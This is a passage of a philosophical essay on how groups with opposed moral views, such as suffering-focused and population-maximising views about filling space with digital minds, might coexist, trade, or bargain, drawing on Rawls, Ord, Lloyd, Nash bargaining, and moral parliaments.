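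Guarantees may best explain why some settlements lasted. The French Protestants lost their fortified towns in 1629, and Louis XIV revoked their legal rights in 1685. In the Holy Roman Empire, the two religious parties settled religious questions in the Diet, the Empire's assembly, by agreement rather than majority vote, and foreign powers guaranteed the Peace of Westphalia. That arrangement survived until the early nineteenth century. But power in the Empire was spread among hundreds of rulers, none of whom could have ended the settlement alone as Louis XIV did in France, so it might have lasted almost as long with weaker guarantees.

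### Truce or principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls uses sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants to explain a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only because it cannot do better at the moment. Both faiths held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If either had become strong enough, Rawls says, it would have stopped tolerating the other. He contrasts this with an "overlapping consensus", in which each side has its own moral reasons to support the arrangement and would go on supporting it even if it became dominant.

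Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into something better as people got used to it and came to value it. Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) shows how a believer might make this change without giving up his religion. Locke argued that God had not put rulers in charge of their subjects' souls, and that force cannot produce sincere faith. Someone who accepts both points can still think that heretics are going to hell, but he stops persecuting them because it would not save them and is not his job.

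Locke's second argument does not apply to a suffering-focused group whose neighbours are filling galaxies with minds in pain. Forcing a heretic to attend mass does not make him believe, but forcing a torturer to stop does end the torture. Nor does the argument apply to the believers who think digital minds are a sacrilege, if they object to the existence of such minds, because shutting the minds down would give them what they want.

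These groups could still accept separation on principle, but they would need other reasons, such as Vinding's commitment to non-violence or a conviction that nobody has the right to rule strangers. Those reasons would have to outweigh the harm a group believes is happening across the border, and this becomes harder as its neighbours create more minds. Without such reasons, separation is a modus vivendi that the group has reason to keep only while it expects to lose a war.

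## Paying others to use their share differently

A group that cannot stop its neighbours from using their share in a way it condemns may be able to pay them to use it differently. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set aside protected areas in the Amazon. Norway and other wealthy countries support the Amazon Fund, which compensates Brazilian farmers who would profit from clearing the rainforest. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that a payment like this addresses a moral externality. Norway's loss is partly physical, because felling the forest warms everyone's climate, but the payment also benefits Norwegians who simply want a rare frog to survive in a forest they will never visit.

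### Moral views as property owners

Lloyd's Property Rights Theory is a detailed attempt to explain how moral views could trade. It concerns a single person, such as J, who is uncertain which view is true. Lloyd imagines that each view J finds credible has an owner, who is certain that the view is true and holds a fraction of J's money equal to her credence in it. The owners can spend their shares in any way open to J, and they can trade and sign contracts with each other. J should then do whatever the owners would jointly do after making all their deals.

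The owners in the charity case have nothing to offer each other, so J splits her money 60 to 40. Deals become possible when there is more than one thing to divide, as in Lloyd's example of Kathleen, who must decide how to spend both her working life and her money. On one of her views the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. The climate owner can buy some of the health owner's working hours with its money and wages. Kathleen then spends part of her career on climate research and part on writing software, and gives everything she can spare to global health.

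In a footnote, Lloyd adds that each owner also cares how the others use their parts, so one owner can pay another not to do something. He compares this to gossip, where if I know something embarrassing about you and can legally repeat it, you can pay me to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

One of his examples works like insurance. A person evenly split between two views, A and B, has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of getting 100 more later. The choice now matters little, since a unit spent on either view's favourite good scores 2 on that view and 1 on the other. The later choice matters more, because a unit spent on B's favourite would then score −16 on A, and a unit spent on A's favourite would score −6 on B, while each would score only 1 on the view that favours it. If both owners always buy their favourites, the expected score is 0 on A and 100 on B. But A's owner could spend its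 50 units now on B's favourite, in return for a promise that B's owner will spend about 25 of its 50 later units on A's favourite if the extra money arrives. The expected scores would then rise to about 36 on A and 115 on B.

Other prices would also leave both owners better off, so Lloyd needs a rule for choosing one. He first discards any deal that is worse for someone than no deal, and any deal that could be improved for one owner without making another worse off. He measures an owner's satisfaction with a remaining deal by the fraction of the remaining deals that the owner considers no better, and picks the deal that makes the least satisfied owner as satisfied as possible. In his examples with two owners, this is the midpoint of the range of remaining deals. He prefers this rule to the better-known Nash solution because it also works for views with unusual attitudes to risk.

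Lloyd's contracts are less binding than commercial ones. If the extra money arrives, he asks what the owners would have agreed to had they known it was coming. B's owner would have insisted on better terms, so it owes A's owner only about 5 units instead of 25. If the person has lost confidence in A in the meantime, A's owner can claim less still. Lloyd does not want a person's past evidence or beliefs to govern her now, which makes sense for one person's conscience. Two groups that bargained on these terms would find the contracts much less useful, because the group that owed money could reduce its payment after the event the contract covered had happened.

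### Who should pay?

In an online discussion of Lloyd's theory, Michael St. Jules asked whether a view's owner who funds something harmful according to another view should have to compensate that other view's owner. Lloyd replied that his theory already deals with such harms, because of the Coase theorem.

The theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that if it is clear who has which rights, and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain to an efficient outcome. Suppose a rancher's cattle do $60 of damage to a neighbour's crops, and a fence would cost $40. The fence will be built whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage, because if he is, he will pay for the fence, and if he isn't, the neighbour will.

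Lloyd argues that the rancher bears a cost even if the law lets his cattle roam, because by refusing a fence he gives up whatever the farmer would have paid him to accept one. In the same way, an owner who insists on a use that another owner abhors gives up the payment it could have received for stopping.

St. Jules answered that this puts the whole cost on the victim, as if society paid polluters to pollute less. The victim might also be unable to afford even a small payment, such as when the offending owner has a harmless second choice that it likes nearly as much. He also worried about extortion, since an owner could threaten to do something it hardly cared about to collect a payment.

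Making the offending side compensate the other would avoid these problems, but St. Jules saw that it could give fringe views far too much. Suppose someone with a fringe view has 1 of 100 units of resources, and considers each unit that others use nine times as bad as a unit of their own is good. To compensate this person fully, the others would have to give them about 89 of their 99 units. St. Jules considered scaling the compensation by the credence in each view, but thought it might fail to make up for the harm. He also wondered whether indifference should be the default, so that nobody could impose burdens on others merely because they cared about something. He found none of these answers fully satisfactory.

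### Buying safeguards against suffering

A payment can achieve a lot in the case of T and S. With equal shares and no deal, the vast population in T's half scores 0.5 on T and −0.5 on S. Safeguards would lower the score on T by 0.05, so T's holders want at least that much in return.

S's holders can compensate T's holders with space. Each unit they hand over for a safeguarded population is worth 0.9 to T's holders, so 0.05 divided by 0.9, or about 0.056 units, is enough. S's holders lose about 0.006 from the population on the ceded space and gain 0.45 from the safeguards in T's half.

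That is the lowest price T's holders would accept. The table compares it with dearer deals.

| Arrangement | Score on T | Score on S |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| S's holders cede 0.056 units, and the whole population has safeguards | 0.5 | −0.056 |
| S's holders cede their entire half, and the whole population has safeguards | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| S's holders cede their entire half, and 44% of the population lacks safeguards | 0.944 | −0.5 |

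The best deal for S's holders is in the second row, and the best for T's holders is in the last. Lloyd's pricing rule gives the deal halfway between them, in the third row. S's holders would then own nothing, but by their own standards they would be much better off than when they owned half of everything.

S's holders have to give up little in this deal because the safeguards reduce what T values by only a tenth. If the safeguards reduced it by half, S's holders would have to cede their entire half of the resources just to persuade T's holders to accept, though they would still gain from doing so.

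Now suppose that T's holders needed permission from S's holders to create any population. Empty space already scores as high as anything can on S, so T's holders would have nothing to offer, and all of space would stay empty. The rancher and the farmer both want money, so they get their fence whoever has the right, but here whether anyone lives in those galaxies depends on who has the right. S's holders might trade their permission if they had other wants, or if T's holders could help relieve suffering elsewhere.

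### The prude and the lewd

S's holders care so much about the other half that they would give up their own. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that preferences like this cause trouble for any rule that turns individual preferences into a choice for society. He required the rule to work for any set of preferences, to rank one outcome above another whenever everyone preferred it, and to let each of at least two people settle some private matter alone. He proved that any rule that meets these conditions will sometimes rank outcomes in a cycle, so that each outcome in the cycle ranks below another.

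His example is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd.

| Person | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, while Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it. If society respects each man's choice about his own reading, Lewd gets the book. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. As Econlib explains, society's preferences then form a cycle, so whichever outcome it picks, it must override somebody's private choice or reject an outcome that both men prefer.

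Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Lewd wants to read the book, but he wants Prude to read it even more. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's rights as "alienable". Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he insists on that right, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book himself. Without his claim there is no circle, and both men prefer this outcome to Lewd's reading the book. S's holders do something similar when they give up space they had a right to keep empty.

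The bargain may not last. Suppose both men could read the book, an outcome Lewd would like best and Prude least. Once Prude had agreed to read it, Lewd would want to read it too, and Prude would rather pretend to read it. If both cheated, Lewd would read the book and Prude would not, which is the outcome they made the bargain to avoid. To enforce the bargain, somebody would have to search Lewd's bedroom and watch Prude read, which would intrude on the choices that the rights were supposed to protect.

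T's holders face the same temptation. After taking the 0.056 units, they could drop the safeguards, which would raise T's score from 0.5 to about 0.556 and lower S's to about −0.556, worse than if S's holders had given them nothing. If S's holders had given up their whole half, cheating would lower S's score to −1.

### Trust between the parties

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of hers to the same cause if he stops eating meat. Each gives up something small for what they consider a large improvement in the world. Ord considers trust the main practical obstacle to moral trades like this one.

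Victoria must first trust that Paul is keeping his side of the deal. Friends can take each other's word, and strangers can ask for receipts, deposit money that they lose if they cheat, or stop cooperating if the other side does. These methods work only while each side can find out what the other is doing. S's holders could pay in instalments and stop paying if the safeguards disappeared. But if the two groups settled galaxies so far apart that neither could inspect the other, S's holders could not tell whether the safeguards were still in place, and they would have no payments left to withhold.

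People who hold T might even think they have a duty to cheat. Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it won't harm anyone's reputation, most theories that judge acts by their consequences imply that it is wrong to keep one's side of it. Total utilitarianism is one such theory. Someone with a strict rule against lying and breaking promises is a safer trading partner.

Victoria must also trust that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Contract law can't help with this, and Paul himself may not know. Similarly, T's holders might already have planned to add safeguards, perhaps because they dislike suffering too, and they would then have a reason to keep quiet about it. Ord adds that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this would make things worse overall, since people who expected it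 to would stop making such offers.

### Poor buyers and many sellers

Payment works badly for a view whose holders have little to pay with. S's holders need at least a tenth of all resources to buy safeguards for everything T's holders would build. With 1%, they could buy safeguards for only about 9% of it, improving their score from −0.99 to −0.91. The minds that suffer, such as the chickens next door, usually own nothing, so they depend on a buyer who happens to care about them.

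Even a rich buyer may struggle if there are many sellers. If a thousand groups held T's half, S's holders could bargain with each separately, and every deal would be worth making because their damage curve is a straight line. With a square-root curve, the last sellers could charge much more. Cutting the condemned use from 10% of resources to 1% reduces the damage from about 32 to 10, so the final 1% does about four times as much damage per unit as the 9% removed. Someone for whom any amount is a catastrophe gains nothing until the last seller signs, so each seller has a reason to wait and then demand nearly everything the buyer has.

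Having several buyers can also make a deal harder to reach. If many countries want the rainforest to survive, each would like the others to pay. A deal between two groups may be a loss to a third. Believers who condemn all digital minds would be horrified if S's holders agreed to let T's population expand in exchange for safeguards. Ord recognises that moral trade can make things worse in the view of people outside the trade, but thinks that if people of all views trade enough, the losses are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

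### Would people accept such deals?

Some people will refuse any amount of money. When Ginges and colleagues added money to a hypothetical peace deal, moral absolutists became angrier. A believer who regards making minds as sacrilege might likewise refuse to take money to tolerate it or to pay to prevent it, though he might respond to a neighbour who gave up something sacred in return. Ord suggests a special currency that buys only moral services, which might ease people's discomfort about putting a price on sacred things.

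Pelc tested how Americans react to moral trades in two surveys in 2024. In one, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause. Half considered the Democrats and Republicans, and half considered groups for and against abortion rights. Each then imagined meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the other side. In the scenario, a mutual friend suggested that both give their money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. About 86% of those considering the parties accepted the deal, as did 73% of those considering the abortion groups.

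Pelc also asked everyone for their main reason to hesitate. The percentages below come from his counts.

| Main concern | Political parties | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| Nobody should make deals about moral or political beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's groups use money more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

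Distrust was the most common single concern on both issues, as Ord would expect. But on abortion, the two moral objections together were more common than distrust, and the share of people worried about betraying their beliefs was three times as high as for the parties.

People who first read that members of Congress trade votes were less willing to accept the idea, the opposite of what Pelc had expected. The effect was stronger among people who judged acts mainly by duties and principles, and it disappeared among those who judged them mainly by results. He suspects the comparison reminded people that they dislike bargaining over principles.

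His other survey ran in the last days before the presidential election and covered 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. This time the money would go to public parks. About 83% accepted the trade, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderate ones. It made no clear difference whether the survey described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed, although in theory people should be keener to trade with a committed opponent, because they gain more when he stops giving. People who made the trade did not become measurably friendlier to the other side.

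Taylor's deal is easier to accept than the one S's holders would offer. In Taylor's deal, both givers make the same sacrifice, neither pays the other, and a children's hospital gets $200. S's holders would have to reward people whose plans they find appalling. Pelc also argues that trades are easiest when people care intensely about different things, as when a vegetarian agrees to use only open-source software and a programmer agrees to stop eating meat. As political identity shapes more of people's moral opinions, they are indifferent to fewer issues and so have less to trade.

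A website called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main American parties in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it never carried out a trade. Ord attributes this to unresolved legal questions, since the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether the scheme was allowed. But Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved it, and that the founder could not raise the $2 million he thought he needed.

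## Bargaining and moral parliaments

Many prices for safeguards would leave both T's holders and S's holders better off than no deal, and Lloyd's rule picks the one in the middle. Economists more often use the rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and the Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point.

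Suppose one deal gives two parties gains of 4 each, and another gives them 2 and 6. Both total 8, but the products are 16 and 12, so the rule picks the equal deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues list four conditions, and only this rule meets all four. Measuring one party's gains in different units must not change the deal. No other possible deal may be better for one party and worse for none. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing a deal the rule did not pick must not change its choice.

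*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies the rule to one uncertain person. Each moral view she finds credible becomes a bargainer, and the paper raises each view's gain to the power of her credence in it before multiplying, so more credible views count for more. Kaczmarek and colleagues multiply the unweighted gains and instead give more credible views a larger share of resources at the start. Neither version requires comparing a point on one view with a point on another.

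### Dividing the gains between T and S

With equal shares and no deal, T scores 0.5 and S scores −0.5. Having a safeguarded population everywhere raises both scores by 0.4, so the product of the gains is 0.16.

No other deal gives as large a product of gains. If a tenth of the population lacked safeguards, the gains would be 0.41 and 0.31, and the product about 0.13. If a tenth of space stayed empty instead, the gains would be 0.31 and 0.41, with the same product. So the Nash solution is the deal that Lloyd's rule picked.

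With plain gains, the solution stays the same as long as T's holders start with 18% to 82% of the resources. If they start with less, part of space stays empty, and if they start with more, part of the population has no safeguards.

### If the talks fail

The answer also depends on what would happen without a deal, as the table shows for equal credences or equal power.

| If the talks fail | Disagreement point (T, S) | Nash solution (T, S) |
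|---|---|---|
| Each side uses its own half freely | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.9, −0.1 |
| A fair coin decides who controls everything | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.9, −0.1 |
| Each side gets its own worst outcome | 0, −1 | 0.9, −0.1 |
| Nobody may use anything | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| T's holders use everything | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

If nobody may use anything without agreement, S's holders accept only empty space, just as they would if T's holders needed their permission. If T's holders may use everything, they accept nothing less, because S's holders have nothing to offer them. Credence and power do not affect the outcome in these two rows. Under the first rule, a person with 1% credence in S would have to leave all of space empty, however confident she was of T.

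Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points for the uncertain person. These include the second row of the table, which they call the random dictator; the third row, which is imaginary because space cannot be both empty and full; and doing nothing. They find none compelling and suggest choosing whichever makes the theory's advice most sensible.

Doing nothing is nearly neutral for J, because keeping her money in the bank harms neither of her causes. With T and S, however, it favors S, because it leaves space empty, which is everything S's holders want.

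The third row has a different problem, which an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt brings out. Abdullah awards grants, and is evenly split between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He receives four applications:

| Application | Score if all animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
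| Eradicating a human disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Abdullah should ignore the rat research, which is worse than the cash on both views. Without it, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. With it, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and the cash wins by 600 to 585. So an application that nobody would fund changes which of the others gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would avoid this by excluding any option that is worse than another on every view.

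Kaczmarek and colleagues take the first row because, like Lloyd, they treat each view as the owner of its share. When the views have nothing to trade, the result is the proportional split they wanted to justify. But someone who doubted that split could object that they assumed it from the start by treating those shares as what each view owns.

A view with little credence can also prevail when a breakdown in bargaining would be far worse for the other side. Suppose one view has 99% credence and another has 1%, and each rates a different option 1 point above the other. If a breakdown would leave the larger view 200 points below its less preferred option, and the smaller view no worse off than under its own less preferred option, then Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the smaller view its way entirely.

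Some views do not fit the method. If a person has any credence in a view on which every outcome is equally good, that view's gain from any deal is zero, so the product of the views' gains is always zero and the rule favors no option. Greaves calls this bad in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. The method also assumes that every view ranks gambles by their expected score, but some do not.

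Suppose a strict view counts any amount of the condemned use as a catastrophe but does rank gambles this way. Let any population at all, safeguarded or not, score −1 on it. Equal shares then score 0.5 on T and −1 on the strict view. Both sides would do better by agreeing to replace the division with a lottery that gives T's holders everything 75% of the time and leaves everything empty the rest of the time. This lottery is the Nash solution, with expected scores of 0.75 on T and −0.75 on the strict view.

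### Ecologists, welfarists and power

When the bargainers are real groups, the disagreement point is a matter of fact. Tomasik sets it at what each side could expect from fighting on, which depends on its chance of winning everything. His deep ecologists and animal welfarists have even chances, so each side could expect 50 from fighting on, compared with about 60 from the compromise.

He also works out what happens when the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. For illustration, he supposes that if the welfarists get a score of w, the best the ecologists can get is 100 − w²/100. Three of the possible compromises are:

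| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Gains over fighting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | about 93 | 6 and 13 | about 79 |
| 34 | about 88 | 14 and 8 | about 118 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 and 4 | 80 |

The second is close to the Nash solution. The weaker side gains more, because the first few concessions cost the ecologists so little.

Tomasik accepts that this kind of compromise rewards power, not merit. A group that expects to become stronger therefore has a reason to wait. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for small concessions. But he notes that a group can also lose by waiting. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

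Groups that plan to spread through space have a reason to reach a deal early. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light years across. Delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. He thinks it would be easiest to divide everything, or agree on one compromise to spread everywhere, before anyone leaves.

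### What linear views have to trade

The ecologists and welfarists gain from a deal because each cares most about something the other would readily give up. Forethought calls two views resource-incompatible if no single use of the same resources could achieve most of the possible value by the standards of both. People who want a pleasant Milky Way and people who want the other galaxies are compatible because they want different resources. T and S are nearly compatible for another reason, which is that a safeguarded population gives each side most of what it wants. Believers who condemn every digital mind are not compatible at all with neighbours who want as many as possible.

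When two linear views want the same galaxies, Forethought expects trade to achieve little. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of one person who wants pleasure and another who wants freedom, each with a galaxy. Both could build societies that are almost as pleasant and almost as free as possible. Each person would then get nearly all of the value they could want from the two galaxies instead of half, so trade at best doubles the value. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on a hundred views, which probably does not exist.

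Tomasik makes a similar point about two imaginary agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. If no object serves both, neither prefers a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources to a two-thirds chance of getting all of them, so they have nothing to gain from a deal. If someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple-maker can offer to use it in return for more resources. The design gives the staple-maker more bargaining power even though its chance of winning a fight has not changed.

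Forethought's limit of two assumes that each person sees the other's galaxy as wasted. Trade can be worth much more when each sees the other's as terrible. If two views each value their own use of a unit at 1 and the other's at −3, an equal split leaves both at −1. A shared use that both valued at 0.9 would move them from a result worse than empty space to one close to the best possible. They would still have to find such a use, and it is less likely to exist the more directly the two views condemn each other.

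Trade can also achieve more when many people share a weaker preference. In another of Forethought's examples, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of himself a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. If they all devote their galaxies to happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for him than one galaxy of simulations of himself. Each would still prefer to keep his own galaxy for simulations while everyone else contributed, so Forethought thinks such goods may need taxes.

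A group that can cooperate like this can also use its resources for something that outsiders abhor. Forethought mentions a coalition that agrees on excessively harsh punishment for wrongdoers, though it expects such cases to matter less because most people's values do not directly oppose one another.

### Bodhisattvas and rivals

Forethought's model of moral diversity has four types of people. "Destroyers" can ruin everything for everyone. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" also have linear aims for distant galaxies, but want to use the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or making copies of themselves. "Easygoers" want a good life for people in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.

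In the model, an auction allocates space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant ones cheaply. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal average wealth, the future achieves B/(B + R) of the possible value. People who hold S would be rivals in this model because they would buy galaxies to keep them empty.

Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses: that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would start from the right intuitions. The result is between one person in a million and one in four. The essay treats rivals as roughly as common as bodhisattvas because the two types share many traits.

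It then asks how many people should hold power, and gets a different answer for each thing that more diversity might bring:

| Effect of adding more holders of power | Beneficial up to about |
|---|---|
| A better chance of including a bodhisattva | 100,000 to 1 million people |
| More people to share the cost of goods that all value a little | 1 million |
| Contact with equals who disagree | 10 to 100 |
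| Champions for rare values that contain an insight | 10,000 |
| A better chance of a bodhisattva, but also of a destroyer | 10,000 |

Forethought concludes that it would be best for between ten thousand and a million people to hold power. It suspects the true figure is higher, because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of people who seize it. The model also assumes that the correct moral view is linear, and that any two holders of power differ as much as two people chosen at random, which would not be true of a clique.

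For moral externalities, the most important assumption is that a rival's galaxy is worth nothing. If the correct view counts it as being as bad as a bodhisattva's is good, the future is worth (B − R)/(B + R) of the maximum. With equal numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals, that is zero instead of half. If a rival's galaxy is three times as bad as a bodhisattva's is good, the same future is worth less than nothing, and adding more people in the same proportions does not improve it. Much would then depend on whether bodhisattvas and rivals could reach a deal.

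### One issue at a time or all at once

Whether moral views can reach a bargain may depend on which choices the bargain covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. On each view, one of these choices matters far more than the other. The first number in each cell is the score on total utilitarianism, and the second is the score on common-sense morality.

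| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, the Nash solution is to let two people die and fund the prevention of extinction, which scores 9 on both views. This gives each view its preferred option on the issue where its stakes are highest. If she considers the choices separately, each has only two options and the views are exactly opposed, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. The four possible results average zero on both views.

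Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious defect. The full benefit comes only from bargaining over one's whole life at once, which nobody can do, and any smaller set of choices seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily settle both her choices together, so she should, but she doesn't have to plan the next forty years.

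Groups that bargain over space could make the same mistake. Suppose the holders of T and S permanently divide the space in half, then discuss safeguards years later. T's holders would lose 0.05 by adding safeguards, and S's holders would have nothing to offer in return because they could no longer cede territory. If the two groups had settled borders and safeguards together, they would have had safeguards everywhere.

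### A parliament of moral views

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a person unsure which moral view is right should imagine a parliament, and he developed the idea with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) gives a fuller version. Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates debate, make deals and vote, and the person does what they decide.

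Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who hold that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If she followed the view with the most delegates, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which 50 delegates would allow. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry.

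That outcome depends on the voting rule. If the option with the most votes won, any view with more than half of the delegates could ignore the rest. Newberry and Ord therefore propose proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Every vote then affects the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority.

Suppose a parliament has 80 delegates for T and 20 for S. If they make no deal, there is an 80% chance of a vast population without safeguards and a 20% chance of empty space, so the expected scores are 0.8 on T and −0.8 on S. If all of them vote for a safeguarded population, the scores are 0.9 and −0.1. S's delegates give up a 20% chance of empty space, the option they like best, to rule out a vast population without safeguards, the option they like least.

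If T instead has 20 delegates and S has 80, the expected scores without a deal are 0.2 for T and −0.2 for S. Both sides still prefer a safeguarded population everywhere to no deal, even though four-fifths of the delegates think space would be better empty.

Delegates can also trade votes on different issues. Suppose that in a parliament of 100, 46 delegates want more money for global health, 44 want to create digital minds, and 10 consider such minds a sacrilege. The 46 do not care about digital minds, and the 10 do not care about the health budget. These two groups agree to support each other, so both the budget and a ban on digital minds pass by 56 votes to 44. The 10 have then banned what the 44 value most. Under proportional-chances voting, the ban would have only a 56% chance of passing, and the 44 could offer something to lower that chance. A rule requiring unanimity would stop the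 ban, but it would also let the 10 block the creation of digital minds.

Many people would dislike letting a lottery decide moral questions. If someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, a lottery with proportional chances would sometimes require her to push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar rule for indivisible choices, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. Since the delegates are imaginary, we can suppose they never find out.

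Real delegates would find out after the first few votes that the majority wins, and the majority would then have no reason to bargain. So this solution works for J but not for a parliament of real groups. Even in J's case, it protects a minority only when some compromise exists. If 60 of her delegates consider all digital minds a sacrilege, the other 40 want there to be contented ones, and no middle option appeals to both, the 60 impose a complete ban.

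A parliament can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose that a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect. It becomes less serious as the parliament decides more questions together, but the decisions then become too complicated to work out.

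### When large stakes dominate

The rule that J should choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The rule treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts, so a small chance that something is terrible can outweigh a large chance that it is good.

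To apply it to T and S, a person must decide how a point on T compares with a point on S. The table shows the recommended use of all space if she multiplies every score on S by the number in the first column.

| Weight of a point on S | Equal credence in T and S | 99% credence in T, 1% in S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Population without safeguards | Population without safeguards |
| 1 | Population with safeguards | Population without safeguards |
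| 100 | Empty space | Population with safeguards |
| 1,000 | Empty space | Empty space |

At a weight of 1,000, a person who is 99% sure that a vast population would be wonderful must leave the universe empty. The Nash solution does not change with the weight, because multiplying all of one view's scores by the same number does not change which deal it selects. If T's owner starts with 99% of the resources and S's owner with 1%, the Nash solution improves S's score only from −0.99 to −0.95, whether a point on S stands for a toothache or a lifetime of torture. The solution would change if the scores on S changed relative to one another, for example if safeguards removed less of the harm.

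Critics call the first kind of result fanatical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even a tiny credence that they do feel is enough to make her devote nearly all her time and money to them. But ignoring stakes can seem just as wrong. In Greaves's example, someone has 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would probably require her to stop. The Nash solution, with a random dictator as the disagreement point, gives her a 90% chance of eating it.

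Newberry and Ord cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's finding that every approach to uncertainty about facts has one of three faults. It lets tiny chances of enormous stakes decide everything, it rejects very good gambles to avoid tiny increases in risk, or it ranks options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. They think a parliament avoids the first fault, fanaticism, largely in exchange for the third.

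A person can also keep one view from dominating expected choiceworthiness by rescaling each view so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same. A point on T and a point on S then count equally, as in the second row of the table. She would choose safeguards whenever her credence in S was between 10% and 90%. Below 10%, she would choose a population without any safeguards, whereas S's owner in a Nash bargain would still get a few. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but in the published paper (2024) they call it an open question which is better.

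## Threats against views that fear the worst

A party to a bargain gets better terms if the other side has more to fear from the talks failing. T's holders get this advantage without making threats, because they want a vast population for its own sake and S's holders will pay them to add safeguards. Someone with no interest in such a population could threaten to create one and demand a similar payment.

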